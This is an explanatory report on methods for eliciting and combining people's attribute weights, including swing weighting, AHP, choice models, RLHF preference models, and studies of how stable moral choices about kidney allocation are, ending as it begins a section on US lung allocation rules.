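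### Trading one attribute for another

Swing weighting requires people to say that one improvement is worth exactly half as much as another, which is an unusual judgement. In a different approach, people adjust one outcome until they like it as much as another. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* provides the standard theory for this approach.

Suppose journeys take from 30 to 70 minutes and cost from $0 to $20. The analyst describes a free trip that takes 70 minutes and asks what price would make a 30-minute trip equally attractive. Someone answers $16. On scales from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the slow trip scores 0 on time and 1 on cost, while the fast trip scores 1 on time and 0.2 on cost. The person likes the trips equally, so their totals must be equal:

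(time weight × 1) + (cost weight × 0.2) = cost weight × 1

The time weight is therefore 0.8 times the cost weight. If the two sum to 1, the time weight is about 0.44 and the cost weight is about 0.56. The answer also means the person would pay $16 to save 40 minutes, or $0.40 a minute.

Each further attribute requires one more trade. Extra trades can also be used to check the earlier answers. Suppose the same person says that a 50-minute trip for $12 is also as good as the slow free one. That values the first 20 minutes saved at $0.60 a minute and, given the earlier answer, the next 20 at only $0.20 a minute. Either one of the answers is mistaken or each additional minute saved is worth less to this person. In the second case, the analyst has to replace the straight-line scale for time with a curve.

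An analyst can also repeat a trade with a third attribute at a different level. If the person would pay $16 to save 40 minutes on a comfortable train but $25 on a crowded one, the rate depends on comfort, so simple addition can't represent their preferences. One remedy is to multiply some of the scores together, so that a very low score on one attribute pulls down the whole result. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes addition as adequate for most government decisions, particularly when officials set the bottom of each scale at the minimum acceptable level.

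### The analytic hierarchy process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process for judgements that people find easier to put into words than into numbers. A person compares attributes two at a time and says whether one is equally, moderately, strongly, very strongly or extremely more important than the other. In *How to make a decision*, Saaty (1990) gives these phrases the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with the numbers in between as compromises. The US transplant community used this kind of comparison in its work on donor lungs.

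Suppose a person judges attribute a to be 3 times as important as b and 5 times as important as c, and b to be twice as important as c. The reverse comparisons are the reciprocals, so b is 1/3 as important as a.

| | a | b | c | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| b | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| c | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the first row's mean is the cube root of 15. The three means add up to 3.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights.

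These answers are slightly inconsistent. If a is 3 times b and b is twice c, then a should be 6 times c, but the person said 5. Saaty uses stones of known weight to explain how he measures such inconsistency. If a table contains the true ratios between the weights of n stones, multiplying the table by the list of weights gives the same list with every entry multiplied by n. When the ratios are only estimates, Saaty looks for a list whose entries the table still multiplies by a single number, and uses that list, called the principal eigenvector, as the weights. The number, written λmax, equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is more than n otherwise. The eigenvector always gives the same weights as the geometric means when there are three attributes, but inconsistent answers can make the two methods disagree when there are four or more.

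In the example, λmax is about 3.0037. Saaty's consistency index is

(λmax − n) / (n − 1) = 0.0037 / 2, or about 0.0018

The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index for tables of the same size filled with random answers. Estimates of that average for three attributes usually fall between 0.5 and 0.6, so the ratio here is between 0.003 and 0.004. Saaty accepts ratios up to about 0.10 and asks people to reconsider their answers if the ratio is higher.

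The limit is generous: with the other two answers unchanged, the person could have said that a is anywhere from 3 to 9 times as important as c and still passed, even though the weight on c would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.09 across that range. A low ratio also doesn't show that the answers are right, because a person who worked out 3 × 2 = 6 without thinking about a and c at all would get a perfect result.

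The scale can force people to be inconsistent. If a is 5 times b and b is 5 times c, the consistent answer for a and c is 25, but the scale ends at 9. Saaty answers that people should compare only things of similar size, not, for example, a football with Mount Everest. In *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990), Holder suggested a multiplicative scale instead and criticised Saaty's attempt to validate the method against physical laws. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2009), Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker responded to other proposed scales by saying that nobody had shown them to be better.

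### Rank reversal

The best-known criticism of the analytic hierarchy process is that adding an option can reverse the order of the existing ones. Suppose two clinics, X and Y, compete for a grant that is judged on two equally weighted attributes. X is 3 times as good as Y on the first attribute, and Y is 4 times as good as X on the second. The method's original form scales the scores on each attribute to sum to 1. X then gets 0.75 and 0.20, for a weighted total of 0.475, and Y wins with 0.25 and 0.80, for a weighted total of 0.525.

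Now a third clinic, Z, identical to Y, applies. The scores become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on the first attribute, and 0.11, 0.44 and 0.44 on the second. X's total is now 0.36, while Y and Z have 0.32 each, so X wins although nothing about X or Y has changed.

The cause is the same as when stretching a scale reversed the ranking of two patients. Adding Z changes what a score of 1 stands for on each attribute, but the weights stay at 0.5 each. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls the resulting rankings arbitrary, because the method assumes that people can set the weights on higher-level attributes without regard to what lies below them. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, avoid the problem by linking the weights to how the scores are rescaled. In the clinic example, scaling each weight in proportion to the growth in its column's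 total gives new weights of about 0.41 and 0.59, and Y ranks above X again.

Saaty and colleagues defend some reversals as reasonable. In their example, a woman slightly prefers hat a to hat b, but when the shop assistant finds a second hat just like a, she may buy b to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. Her reason is a good one, but it depends on her wanting something unusual. A hospital that ranks patient B ahead of patient A has no such reason to reverse the order when a second patient has the same condition as B.

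When the order should stay fixed, Saaty and colleagues recommend a version that divides each score by the best score on that attribute instead of by the total. X then gets 1 and 0.25, Y gets 0.33 and 1, and adding a copy of Y changes none of these scores. A later option that beats the original best can score above 1, so the earlier scores still don't change. This solves the problem in the clinic example, and it seems the better default for a reward function that will score new cases as they arrive.

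Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick raised another objection. Someone whose answers are inconsistent can judge a's lead over b to be greater than c's lead over d and yet get weights that imply the opposite. In Bana e Costa and Vansnick's own method, MACBETH, people describe each difference with one of six phrases, from "very weak" to "extreme", and a computer looks for scores that fit all the answers. Saaty and colleagues complain that more than one set of scores may fit and that the method changes people's judgements without asking them. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, however, when no scores fit, the program takes the person through the conflicting answers until the conflict is resolved. That seems better than averaging out a contradiction the person never sees, though the Government Analysis Function warns that methods of this kind take longer and make the results harder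 to explain.

### Inferring weights from choices

In a choice experiment, people pick between options that differ in several attributes, and a statistician estimates the weights that best explain their choices. People don't have to name any numbers. Because they sometimes choose differently when faced with the same options, the statistician needs a model of how likely each choice is.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the common Bradley-Terry model. If S(x) and S(y) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers x is

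P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(x) − S(y)) / β))

where β says how error-prone the person is. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. If x leads by β, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if x leads by twice β, it is about 88 per cent. When each score is a weighted sum of attributes, economists call this a logit model.

Suppose researchers offer 100 travellers a route that saves 10 minutes. At a price of $4, 73 of them accept, and at $8 only 27 do. With β set to 1, these percentages correspond to score differences of +1 and −1. If t is the weight on a minute saved and d the weight on a dollar, then

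10t − 4d = 1

10t − 8d = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d = 0.5, so t = 0.3. A minute is therefore worth 0.3 / 0.5 = $0.60. Real studies have many more answers than unknowns, and usually no weights fit every answer exactly. Statisticians then choose the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Larger weights in such a model mean that people choose more predictably, not that they care more. If 88 travellers had accepted at $4 and 12 at $8, the weights would have doubled to 0.6 and 1, but a minute would still be worth $0.60.

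Pooling the answers also mixes up differences between people with inconsistency in each person's choices. The 100 travellers might all value a minute at about $0.60 and choose a little erratically. Or 27 of them might firmly value it above $0.80, 27 below $0.40 and the rest somewhere in between. The two equations are the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need several answers from each person.

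The logit model also handles duplicate options badly. With more than two options, it makes each option's share proportional to e raised to that option's score. Suppose half of travellers take the train and half take the bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses a new colour. The model predicts that the train and each colour of bus will get a third of the travellers. In reality, most train passengers would keep taking the train.

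### Choosing the next question

In a fixed survey, the answers to many questions are predictable from earlier ones, so an analyst can learn more by choosing each question based on the previous answers. If a traveller pays $4 to save 10 minutes, a minute is worth at least $0.40 to them. If they then refuse to pay $8, a minute is worth less than $0.80. The next price to try is $6, because either answer halves the remaining range. If the traveller accepts, the range becomes $0.60 to $0.80, and if they refuse, it becomes $0.40 to $0.60. Six more answers, including the one to the $6 question, would narrow the range to less than one cent.

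The same idea works with any number of attributes. Write x and y for the lists of attribute values of two outcomes and w for the list of weights. A person who finds x at least as good as y has told the analyst that

w·(x − y) ≥ 0

which means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives zero or more. For the traveller who pays $4, the differences are 10 minutes gained and 4 dollars lost, so 10t − 4d ≥ 0 and t/d ≥ 0.40. In geometric terms, the condition cuts the set of possible weights with a flat plane and keeps the half-space on one side. Each answer cuts away another piece, and a good question makes the plane pass near the middle of what is left.

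### From a list of aims to a reward function

Shi and Knox use cuts of this kind in the last step of a procedure that starts from a plain-language description of the task. As in the earlier car journey example, the designer first asks why each stated aim matters, continuing until only the underlying aims, called fundamental objectives, are left.

The designer then finds measurable attributes for each objective. For example, peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) can serve as a proxy for collisions. If no proxy exists, Shi and Knox advise breaking the objective into more concrete parts. If the system could score well on a proxy without doing what people want, they advise using several proxies that would be hard to exploit at once.

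This can produce more attributes than the designer wants to measure, so the designer next chooses a cheaper set. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An attribute counts as covered if the designer measures it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose the time a trip takes depends only on distance and traffic. If measuring time costs 5, distance 1 and traffic 2, the designer can cover time at a cost of 3 by measuring distance and traffic. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest set is the same problem as finding the cheapest way to block every path through a network, which standard algorithms solve quickly. If the designer doesn't know all the costs or causes, Shi and Knox suggest starting with the attributes that best represent the objectives and replacing expensive ones with cheaper causes until the set fits a budget.

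This step needs care because it can undo some of what the first step achieved. People care about how long the trip takes, and they care about traffic only because it causes delay. If the diagram leaves out a cause of delay, such as a badly timed stop for fuel, a reward function that measures only distance and traffic won't count that delay. Replacing an effect with its causes also assumes that the causes combine in a way the reward function can represent.

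The last step finds the weights for the remaining attributes. A computer generates pairs of outcomes, and a person says which outcome in each pair is better. The computer tracks the region of weights that fits every answer so far, finds a central point in it and builds the next pair so that the answer will cut the region near that point. Shi and Knox discuss two existing ways to choose this point. The analytic centre is the point with the largest product of distances to the region's boundaries. The volumetric centre takes account of volume, and using it removes more of the region per question, so they recommend it when it is especially important to ask few questions.

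Both methods need on the order of n log κ questions, where n is the number of attributes, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. For ten attributes with R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 1,000. The formula describes how the number of questions grows, not the exact number for any one task. Doubling the number of attributes slightly more than doubles the number of questions, while halving the tolerated error adds only a fixed number for each attribute. Great precision therefore takes fairly few extra questions, at least if people can answer the last and finest ones.

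The guarantee depends mainly on a linear reward function and on answers that all fit a single set of weights. Shi and Knox do not model human error and report no experiments. If a traveller values a minute at $0.70 but refuses the $6 offer by mistake, the computer discards every value above $0.60. The traveller then accepts every later offer, and the range narrows towards $0.60. The mistake goes undetected because the computer never again asks about a price of $6 or more.

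Repeating a question is the simplest way to catch a mistaken answer, but Shi and Knox's method never does this, which they count as an advantage. A Bradley-Terry model tolerates mistakes better, since one wrong answer makes the true weights less probable without ruling them out. Combining the two approaches would be safer, by choosing questions that split the likely range of weights while allowing for some error in each answer.

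Invented pairs may also be unlike anything the person has met. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and shifting the outcomes towards familiar ones. This should make the questions easier to answer, but a rounded question no longer splits the region exactly where the original would have.

### Judging whole behaviours

A pilot may recognise a well-flown landing without being able to say how much a degree of pitch should count against a metre of drift. Researchers can show such a person whole behaviours instead of lists of numbers, then use a computer to find which measurements explain the person's judgements. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) does this with a reward tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on measurements in which each branch ends in a reward. For example, one test might be whether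 a car is within a certain distance of its goal, and a "yes" might lead to a high reward.

To build the tree, the computer first estimates the quality of each run from people's comparisons. It spreads that quality evenly over the moments of the run, then looks for the tests that best separate good moments from bad ones. A person can read the finished tree, but not the large neural networks that engineers often use to learn rewards. Unlike a linear score, a tree can also represent thresholds.

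Bewley and Lecue collected judgements from 62 people on recordings of four simulated tasks, with about 600 comparisons for each task. They then trained programs using the trees built from these judgements. The programs learned to balance a pole and land a spacecraft almost as well as programs trained on error-free comparisons made by a computer. They failed to learn the other two tasks, driving a car to a goal and crossing a maze to reach food. The participants had rated the two tasks the programs learned as the easiest to judge.

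The tree for the car showed what had gone wrong. It rewarded the car for getting close to the goal, but also penalised it for leaving a narrow corridor and, in some places, rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car had always started out facing right, so most of the successful runs that people saw were straight drives along that corridor. The computer had therefore learned to reward a common feature of good runs that wasn't what made them good.

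Bewley and Lecue also had one person give feedback while the programs were still learning. In the first attempt at the spacecraft task, they stopped updating the tree after 100 runs. The tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the program learned to crash. They then spread the same amount of feedback over more runs, so the person could react to the crashes. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the program landed softly. A test with one participant can't show how often the approach works, but it suggests that people should keep giving judgements as new kinds of behaviour appear.

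Bewley, Lawry and Richards later applied reward trees to three jet-handling tasks: following another aircraft, chasing it and landing. The trees performed about as well as neural networks. However, the researchers generated the preferences from formulas they had written instead of asking pilots, so the experiment tested how well a tree can recover a known reward function rather than whether it can capture a pilot's skill.

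Comparing behaviours two at a time can be slow. In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues instead give the user a map on which each dot is a behaviour produced by a different set of weights, with similar behaviours close together. The user selects a cluster and sees sample videos, graphs of the movements and the weights behind them. In their example, the user wants a simulated walking figure to do the splits. The reward function combines the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. In one cluster, with large weights on straightness, the figure stays rigid and falls over. Another cluster contains clumsy attempts at the splits, so the user searches there and settles on weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

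Shi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who were looking for one target among 200 random points. After about 15 queries, their method averaged 0.954 with one model of human error and 0.972 with another, where 1 meant finding the target exactly. Paired comparisons averaged 0.929 and 0.904. The advantage may be smaller for real people, because each query in the new method asks them to judge two whole clusters instead of two behaviours. The method also requires a program that has already learned how to behave under every set of weights, so it suits fine-tuning in a simulator better than decisions about patients or immigrants.

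### Combining several people's weights

When several people supply weights, someone has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose a panel of eight doctors and two patients sets the weights for the treatment programme, which ranks patient A first if urgency has more than 3/7 (about 0.43) of the weight. Each doctor wants an urgency weight of 0.6, and each patient wants 0.2.

| Rule | Urgency weight | Treated first |
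|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten people | 0.52 | A |
| Majority vote on the weight | 0.60 | A |
| Equal weight for doctors and patients | 0.40 | B |
| Equal weight for surgeons, physicians and patients | 0.47 | A |

The last two rules average within each group and then across the groups. Weighting the groups equally prevents a large profession from outvoting a small number of patients. However, it gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups, since splitting the doctors into surgeons and physicians puts A back in first place.

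If everyone prefers weights closer to their own, a majority vote on a single weight leads to the median, the middle value when all the answers are in order. Nobody can shift the median much by exaggerating. If one doctor asked for 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average would rise from 0.52 to 0.56 but the median would stay at 0.60. With three or more attributes there may be no such middle point, because majorities can prefer one set of weights to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

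Averaging weights and voting on options can also lead to different choices. Suppose half of a panel puts 0.9 of the weight on cost and 0.1 on quality, and the other half does the reverse. One option scores 1 on cost and 0 on quality, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.6 on both. With averaged weights of 0.5 each, the third option wins with 0.6, against 0.5 for each of the others. But everyone ranks it second, so it would get no votes if panel members voted only for their favourite.

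Ratios should be combined with the geometric mean rather than the ordinary average. If one person says that a is 4 times as important as b and another says that it is a quarter as important, the ordinary average is 2.125 in favour of a. But if the same answers are written as ratios of b to a, the average is 2.125 in favour of b. The geometric mean is 1 either way. Saaty and colleagues say that, under fairly general conditions, it is the only way of combining such judgements that respects reciprocals. They accept that when people's comparisons are inconsistent, the combined result may rank option B above option A even though every member prefers A, but they ask why a group that has agreed to the procedure should mind. A group might well mind, since it would be following a ranking that none of its members agrees with. This can't happen if the group averages its members' weights and applies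 them to fixed scores, because each option's group total is then the average of its totals for the individual members.

Many workshops combine weights without a formula. In the procedure that *Multi-criteria analysis* recommends, participants first write down their ratings privately. The group then sees how the ratings are spread, and those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons. After a discussion, a smaller group, usually the decision maker or senior participants, sets the final weight. Writing ratings down first keeps people from copying one another, but most participants only advise on the weights. According to the manual, whose preferences count most is ultimately a political question.

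If the participants can't agree on the weights, the manual suggests carrying two or more sets forward, since they may still agree on an option. The surgeons, physicians and patients on the treatment panel could disagree about whether urgency should be weighted 0.47 or 0.60, but A ranks first with either weight.

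## How reliable are the judgements people give?

Every elicitation method treats people's answers as evidence of how much they value each attribute. A simple way to check that evidence is to repeat a question and see whether the answer changes.

### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make the same choices about donor kidneys when asked again. Participants recruited online could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and said which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order to make them harder to recognise.

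The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the answers of those who completed at least 300 questions, 19 in the first and 52 in the second. In the second study, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, obesity and the hours they could work after the transplant.

When one patient had an obviously stronger claim, participants chose the same patient about 99 per cent of the time. On the second study's three contested pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice in 12 to 14 per cent of answers. Someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would do so about 40 per cent of the time, so the answers were far from random. Still, only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

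Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the contested pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair compared with 9.1 when they kept to it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes well either, because one of the obvious pairs differed on all five features, like the contested pairs.

The best explanation for the changed answers was that some choices were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights from their choices and used them to score the patients. On contested pairs, participants were more consistent when their weights put the two patients' scores further apart. The correlation was 0.43, which leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the researchers did not test whether closeness causes people to change their answers.

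Inconsistent answers are a problem for methods that learn weights quickly by asking about close calls. Suppose each answer has a 14 per cent chance of differing from the person's usual one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in ten questions is about 78 per cent. Shi and Knox's procedure could not recover from such an error because it never repeats a question.

A person who changes their answer may also be indifferent between the patients, so either choice fits their values. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients. A system that treats a casual choice between equals as a firm preference would apply that preference to every similar patient.

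The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session. In the second study, models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. Models trained on a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89 per cent, because each had so few answers to learn from. Comparing the 80 per cent with 89 is therefore fairer than comparing it with 73, and suggests a real but moderate change in a person's judgements from one session to the next.

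### Noise or a change of mind?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same group, analysed responses from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of options.

The most consistent participants relied increasingly on a single feature as the sessions went on. The least consistent kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group. For that group, the models also tended to become less accurate the more questions participants had answered since training.

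Someone who starts by weighing eight features and ends by looking mainly at years of life gained may have become tired, or may have worked out what they care about most. A designer should prefer the early answers in the first case and the later ones in the second, but both cases could produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices.

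Some of those reasons appear in 20 interviews with members of the US public, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). The interviewees discussed which features should matter, then chose between patients. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. One first said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This looks more like learning than noise, since the person had found a reason that their first answer overlooked.

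The interviews also cast doubt on the linear score, because ten people used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, one thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not whether they had one or two, since losing a parent would be terrible either way. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Many participants said that assigning weights best described their approach, but they could give only relative weights when asked.

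Fitting a weighted sum to such people's decisions can make them look less consistent than they are. Someone who ignores waiting time below five years will seem to weigh it differently from case to case, although their rule stays the same. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents models that apply a learned rule to each feature and then combine the results. On kidney choices, these models predicted people's decisions at least as accurately as earlier models.

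### How the question changes the weight

Repeating a question can't reveal an error that affects every answer in the same way. To find such errors, researchers change the question in a way that should have a known effect on the weights, or no effect, and check whether people's answers match.

One such test changes an attribute's range. If the range of prices doubles, the weight on price should double relative to the others. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran this test in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* (1978). They had students weight attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, then weight them again after one range had changed. The students were told to take ranges into account. Of 40 new weights from 20 students, only 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct.

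The researchers then tried a much simpler problem. They told 34 students that mileage was twice as important as weight in choosing among three cars, and asked what should happen if every car's mileage doubled. The ratio of the weights should rise from 2:1 to 4:1, giving weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Five students gave that answer, but 24 said nothing should change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" partly explained the result, since people may think of importance as a fixed feature of an attribute, whatever the options.

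The size of this error depends on the elicitation method. A common index of range sensitivity is 0 when people don't adjust their weights at all and 1 when they adjust them fully. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods, and Monat gives the index for each:

| Method | Range sensitivity (1 is correct) |
|---|---|
| Rating importance directly | 0.12 |
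| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trading one attribute for another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Swing weighting and trade-offs are better, but they can still leave enough error to change a decision. In Monat's car example, the Accord scores higher than the Cavalier when the buyer fully adjusts the weights, but if the buyer adjusts them only to an index of 0.62, the Cavalier still scores higher, 5.07 to 4.94.

Trade-offs also have their own bias. Fischer found that they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. Two analysts who interview the same person could therefore produce different reward functions if one uses trade-offs and the other uses swing weights.

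Monat proposes fixing each scale in advance, using the best and worst levels the decision maker can realistically imagine, so that the weights don't need adjusting whenever the list of options changes. This suits a system that will score a stream of new cases. But people still need to have those levels in mind when they set the weights, or they will make the same error.

Another test is to split an attribute into parts, which should leave its total weight unchanged. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, described three objectives to participants using three, four, five or six attributes in total. Participants gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

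In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest that people start with equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose someone's ideal weights are 0.6 for urgency and 0.4 for benefit, but they move only halfway there from equal weights. With two attributes, they give urgency 0.55. If an analyst splits benefit into extra years, mobility and freedom from pain, each of the four attributes starts at 0.25, and moving halfway gives urgency 0.425, just below the crossing point of 3/7. If each patient's scores on the three parts equal their old benefit score, patient B moves ahead of patient A only because benefit was split.

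Splitting an attribute may not affect everyone's weights in the same way. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that group averages don't describe individuals, and *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports that splitting can lower an attribute's weight as well as raise it. An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction. It is better to have the same person weight the attributes both split and unsplit, and to discuss any difference.

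### Do people have weights before anyone asks?

So far, "error" has meant the gap between a person's answers and the weights they hold. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often hold no such weights, because they partly construct their preferences while answering.

Their best-known experiments, from the early 1970s, used pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A plausible explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. No single ranking of the two bets fits both answers, and it isn't obvious which answer is the mistake.

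If people have fixed weights and answer a little carelessly, averaging many answers will bring the analyst closer to those weights. But if the question helps create the weights, averaging only measures more precisely how people respond to that question. Analysts therefore need to ask in several ways, show people where their answers conflict and let them decide which to keep. This process partly shapes the resulting weights, so people should be able to see how the analyst arrived at them.

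The kidney studies limit this view, because people who choose the same patient 99 per cent of the time when one claim is much stronger aren't making up their values on the spot. A reasonable reading is that people know which attributes matter, in which direction, and often roughly how much, but the question they are asked can easily influence the exact rate at which they trade one attribute against another.

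### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

If answers depend on the question, designers could choose questions that produce answers their software can interpret correctly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a program on people's comparisons of its behaviour. To learn rewards from these comparisons, designers have to assume a rule that links people's preferences to rewards.

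The researchers used a simple driving game in which each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose one clip shows a car making three moves away from the goal and picking up two coins, for a total of −1. Another shows a car making three moves straight towards the goal, for −3. The common "partial return" rule counts only the points within the clip, so it ranks the first car higher. The "regret" rule counts how far the driving falls short of the best possible. The first car needs six more moves than the second to reach the goal, so it will finish 4 points behind, and the regret rule ranks the second car higher. If a program is built on one rule when people are following the other, it will interpret their answers wrongly.

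All the participants learned the game's points before they compared any clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tried several ways of encouraging them to follow one rule or the other:

| Method | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score under the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule in one game and testing in another | Yes | No |
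| Changing the wording of the question | Yes, but small | Not significant |

About 40 people took part in each group when the researchers displayed the scores, but the other groups had only nine or ten. Displaying scores is impractical in real training, because nobody can calculate them without knowing the reward function. Changing the wording of the question is much easier. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one question meant to move people towards a third rule moved them significantly towards regret instead.

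When people's answers followed a rule more closely, the program usually learned rewards that led to good driving. The exception was the partial return rule. People trained in it followed it closely, but the program learned worse rewards from their answers than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, since answers that follow it may not contain enough information to identify the rewards.

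Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is a fair description of the game, where the researchers set the points and participants only had to apply them. But for the same reason, the experiments can't show whether such training would leave people's own values unchanged in tasks where nobody sets the points for them.

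The researchers' example of a lottery helps separate the two possibilities. Winning is better than losing when judged by partial return, but buying a ticket was a poor decision when judged by regret. Someone can believe both, so telling them which question to answer removes an ambiguity without changing what they value. By contrast, if a trainer taught people to choose whichever kidney patient would gain more years of life, their answers would become more consistent only because the trainer had replaced their view of fairness with another. Consistency therefore can't show that training has improved the measurement. A better test is to show people the decisions that follow from the learned weights, including in cases outside the training, and ask whether they accept them.

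### How much do exact weights matter?

Errors in weights often do little harm. Although the students in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment almost never adjusted their weights correctly, the errors changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a broader case for rough weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A "proper" linear model uses weights fitted statistically to past results. An "improper" one uses weights set some other way, such as making them all equal. People still choose the attributes and decide whether each counts for or against. Dawes argued that equal weights predict outcomes such as students' later grades nearly as well as fitted weights do. Equal weights can even do better on new cases, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its chance variation.

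The arithmetic shows why this works and when it stops working. Take two attributes with the same spread and a correlation of r, and compare a score that weights them 0.7 and 0.3 with one that weights them equally. The correlation between the two scores is

√((1 + r) / (1.16 + 0.84r))

| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
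| −0.5 | 0.82 |
| −0.9 | 0.50 |

Both sets of weights produce nearly the same ranking when people who do well on one attribute tend to do well on the other, as with school grades and test scores. The rankings can be very different when the attributes conflict, as speed and low cost often do.

Attributes also often conflict among the best options, even if they rarely do in the full list. Suppose a patient C, who scores 0.3 on both urgency and benefit, joins patients A and B. C comes last with any positive weights, but the weights decide whether A or B goes first, because A is better on urgency and B on benefit. A computer that searches thousands of options will discard all those like C, leaving a set in which any option that is better on one attribute is worse on another. Equal weights could therefore score well on average over the full list and still choose the wrong winner.

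Dawes's evidence for equal weights comes from prediction, where later results show which weights work better, but no later result shows how many years of life should outweigh a longer wait for a kidney. Equal weights are also not a neutral value judgement, because their effect depends on how the analyst scales and divides the attributes. For example, splitting one of two attributes into two parts and weighting all three equally raises its share of the total from a half to two thirds.

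Exact weights therefore matter most for close trade-offs, where people are least likely to give the same answer twice. For patients A and B, the analyst only needs to know whether urgency deserves more than 3/7 of the weight. Asking about that trade-off on several days and in several ways would be more useful than calculating the weight to two decimal places from a single interview.

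## What happened when the US transplant community set weights for donor lungs?

Close trade-offs are common on the waiting list for donor lungs, where a very sick patient far from the donor may compete with a healthier one nearby. In 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the US rules for allocating organs, began replacing fixed patient categories with a single points total for each patient. To set the weights for lungs, it had researchers infer weights from past rankings, asked patients and professionals for their views, and studied computer simulations of the results.

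### The weights in the old rules

Under the old rules, a computer sorted patients into six zones by distance from the donor hospital. The nearest zone reached 250 nautical miles, and everyone in it came before everyone farther away. Within each zone the computer sorted patients by age group and blood type, and only then by medical need. For patients aged 12 or over, it measured need by the lung allocation score. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give the formula:

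score = 100 × (days with a transplant − 2 × days without one + 730) / 1,095

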